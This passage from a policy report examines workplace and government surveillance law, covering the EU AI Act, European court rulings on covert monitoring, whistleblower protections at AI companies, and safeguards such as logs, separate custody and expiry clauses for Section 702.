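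In December 2025 an appeals court applied the same legal theory to two bodies that hear workers' complaints. It ruled that the president may freely remove members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, and of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which protects organising in private firms. A federal employee dismissed after a search for dissenters may therefore have to appeal to board members whom the president can remove. The NLRB can't decide appeals in unfair labour practice cases without a quorum, according to the law firm Proskauer.

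Christakis and colleagues also describe a safeguard that may survive these rulings. The Data Protection Review Court hears Europeans' complaints about American surveillance, and a Justice Department regulation, rather than a statute, protects its judges' independence. Courts have long held that the executive must obey its own regulations until it repeals them, and repeal requires a public process with stated reasons. An agency could protect the auditors of its monitoring system in the same way, although the executive could still start the process of repealing the regulation.

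Judges have been the most effective check since 2025. They limited the use of tax and Medicaid records, and Judge Lin blocked the wider measures against Anthropic. But a court can act only when someone with a right to sue brings a case, and by then an agency may already have shared the data.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and regulates others as "high-risk". Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit this ban to systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing patterns. The ban therefore does not cover software that judges from an email's wording whether its writer is angry with management.

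The Act treats AI as high-risk if its maker intends it to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. Most software that assigns risk scores to employees seems to fit, although a supplier might argue that its product monitors data, not people. An employer that buys a system for another purpose and then uses it in a high-risk way takes on the maker's legal duties. Few other rules anywhere directly attach legal consequences to function creep.

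The Act's exception for fraud applies only to one item in its list of high-risk uses, though people often misread it. That item covers AI that assesses whether someone is creditworthy, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". A bank's card-fraud detector benefits from the exception, but an employer can't use it to exempt a system that scores staff for signs of theft.

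Public benefits are a separate item, which covers AI that evaluates eligibility or helps to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. The fraud exception doesn't apply there either. It is less clear whether the item covers a model that only selects claims for investigation, because an agency could argue that the investigator, not the model, evaluates eligibility. Courts will probably have to settle this.

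The Act also bans predicting whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based only on profiling or personality traits. It still allows AI that supports a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime, so a score derived from suspicious bank transfers could be lawful.

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a government agency or a private contractor. A ministry that monitors staff on a classified network can therefore claim the exclusion. If it also uses the system for ordinary personnel decisions, the use is no longer exclusively for national security and the Act applies.

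Employers that use high-risk systems will have to assign competent people to oversee the software, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before putting it into use. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses described here. In the meantime, the GDPR still requires a lawful basis and a specified purpose for collecting personal data.

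The Platform Work Directive, another European law, goes further for a small group of workers. It bans digital labour platforms, such as food delivery apps, from using automated monitoring to process workers' private conversations or emotional state, or to predict whether they will exercise rights such as joining a union. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Office workers have to rely on more general rules for protection against software that predicts union activity.

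### Covert monitoring and the duty to tell

The European Court of Human Rights allows employers to monitor staff secretly only if they have a good reason. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket's monthly losses had risen to almost €25,000. The manager told staff about the visible cameras he installed but not about others hidden and aimed at the tills, and after ten days he had footage of employees helping to steal goods. By 14 votes to 3, the court found no violation of the employees' privacy. It said the slightest suspicion would not have justified secret filming, but stressed that the manager had reasonable grounds to suspect serious theft, the recording was brief, and only a few people saw it.

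In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), by contrast, the court ruled 11 to 6 for an engineer whose company had dismissed him for using a work messaging account for private conversations. The company had read messages to his brother and his fiancée. The court found that the Romanian judges had not properly examined whether the company had warned him that it might read the content, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method. Together the cases suggest that a short search after a real loss can be lawful without a warning, but that continuously scoring everyone's messages would be difficult to defend if staff didn't know about it.

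American law requires much less of private employers. A 1986 federal law restricts the interception of messages but has broad exceptions for consent and for employers that run their own systems. Since 2022, New York has required employers to tell new staff in writing about electronic monitoring, though a single notice can cover nearly all of it. California gives employees some rights over their personal data, but in October 2025 its governor vetoed a bill that would have required human review when employers rely on software to discipline or dismiss people.

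In 2022 the NLRB's top lawyer proposed treating monitoring as presumptively illegal if it would tend to discourage a reasonable employee from organising. Her successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025. The law against spying on union activity remains, but workers have to show what the employer did, which is difficult when the employer holds all the records.

The Australian state of New South Wales has one of the older laws written specifically for workplace surveillance. Since 2005, employers there have normally had to give 14 days' written notice of surveillance. To monitor someone covertly, they need permission from a magistrate, who decides whether the suspicion is serious enough and can grant it only for investigating unlawful activity at work. In neighbouring Victoria, a parliamentary committee recommended a new law in 2025 that would require workplace surveillance to be reasonable,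 necessary and proportionate. National law has allowed Australians to sue over serious invasions of privacy since June 2025, but the main national privacy law still exempts most private employers' handling of staff records.

### Whistleblowers at AI companies

Whistleblower law matters more where official oversight bodies are weak, and few inspectors have a right to see what AI companies do with their strongest models.

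California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if it could lead to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

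The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who found a suppressed test result might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It covers reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to journalists, and it doesn't stop a company from searching its records for the source of a news story. It also might not cover an employee who reported that an AI company was using its leak-detection tool against critics of management, because that would be a serious abuse of power but probably not a catastrophic risk.

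European law is broader in one respect. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It can protect people who go to the press if they have already reported the problem to the authorities without result, or if the public faces imminent danger. But the directive protects reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worries employees at AI companies may be legal.

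### More concentrated or only more capable

Companies and the US government differ in whether the five powers have changed hands since 2024. In an American firm without a union, management already held all five. Language models make its control more capable, but it hasn't gained a formal power from anyone else. Staff may have lost some of their informal power to refuse, but that is harder to track.

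Control within the federal government has become more concentrated since January 2025. The president's anti-fraud orders moved decisions about targets and purpose closer to the White House. The dismissals and the removal rulings weakened the auditors. More agencies can now see each other's data, but these agencies answer to the same president. Orders, dismissals and court rulings, rather than AI, caused these changes.

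AI could still make the result more powerful by reducing the number of people needed to use the data. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to watch civil rights groups, anti-war protesters and women's organisations, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security. That is about 67 files per agent. Today's models could draft as many profiles from purchased data, with a few analysts checking the results. Staffing figures, such as the number of people each investigator examines in a year, would show whether agencies are moving in that direction.

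A few companies supply the clouds and models that many governments and employers depend on, and each can see or restrict more than a software seller could twenty years ago. In the Pentagon dispute, the government prevailed over the supplier, at least for now, but other customers have less leverage. A mid-sized employer can hardly threaten Microsoft, and a small country may have few alternatives to American clouds.

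### Safeguards with a track record

Purpose limits are the most common safeguard, and their record is mixed. The American tax statute has restrained officials because it lists precise conditions that a judge can check. The government's assurance to Medicaid patients, however, did not stop it from sharing their addresses. Even a strict statute can fail in an emergency, as when Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records during the Second World War. The historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer later found that the Census Bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

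Regulators can punish a breach only if they find out about it. In 2020 Hamburg's data protection authority fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million because managers at a service centre had recorded details of employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs, and used them in decisions about their jobs. The practice had gone on for years and came to light when a configuration error made the files visible throughout the company for a few hours.

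Under separate custody, the body that wants to search the data doesn't hold it. Congress tried this with phone records in 2015. The NSA had been storing records of most Americans' calls, but under the new system the phone companies kept them and the agency needed a court order for each target. The agency still received more than 500 million records in 2017 from orders covering 40 targets, because each order also reached the people a target had called and the people they had called. In 2018 it deleted three years of records after finding that companies had sent data it had no right to receive, and in 2019 it stopped using the programme. The privacy board later reported that the new system had cost $100 million and had only twice produced information the FBI didn't already have. Separate custody reduced the collection considerably, but it introduced new errors, and it took the board's outside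 review to establish that the remaining collection had little value.

Logs have worked best when outsiders read them and could demand changes. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and the FBI could search those communications for information about Americans. Government lawyers audited the search records, and they and the court that supervises the programme found improper searches about protesters, crime victims and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI then changed its software so that staff had to opt in to searching this data, and it required written reasons and approval for large batches of searches.

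According to official figures, there were almost 3 million searches for Americans in 2021, about 119,000 in 2022 and about 5,500 in 2024. The 2021 total is a misleading starting point because nearly 2 million of those searches came from one hacking investigation. But the fall after 2022 is still large, and it is some of the best evidence that independent review can change how officials use a surveillance system. It doesn't prove that every remaining search was proper, and a log records only what the software counts as a search.

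Expiry dates force legislators to decide again whether to keep a law, which made a large difference for Section 702. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, adding some restrictions along the way, then let it lapse on 12 June 2026. The lapse was a real setback for the government, which says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme, according to Michigan Public (2026).

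The surveillance continued anyway because existing court orders remain valid until they expire, up to a year after the court issued them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The court approved the programme in March, so it can run until March 2027, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) notes. After that, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. Two senior senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

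To avoid this problem, an expiry clause for a workplace or benefits system would need to state when the legal power ends, when collection stops and when the organisation must delete the data. Legislators also need to know how the system has performed before they vote. The court's March opinion describes "major compliance problems" with Section 702, according to EPIC, a privacy campaign group. The government had not released the opinion by late November, when EPIC sued to obtain it while Congress was discussing whether to bring the law back.
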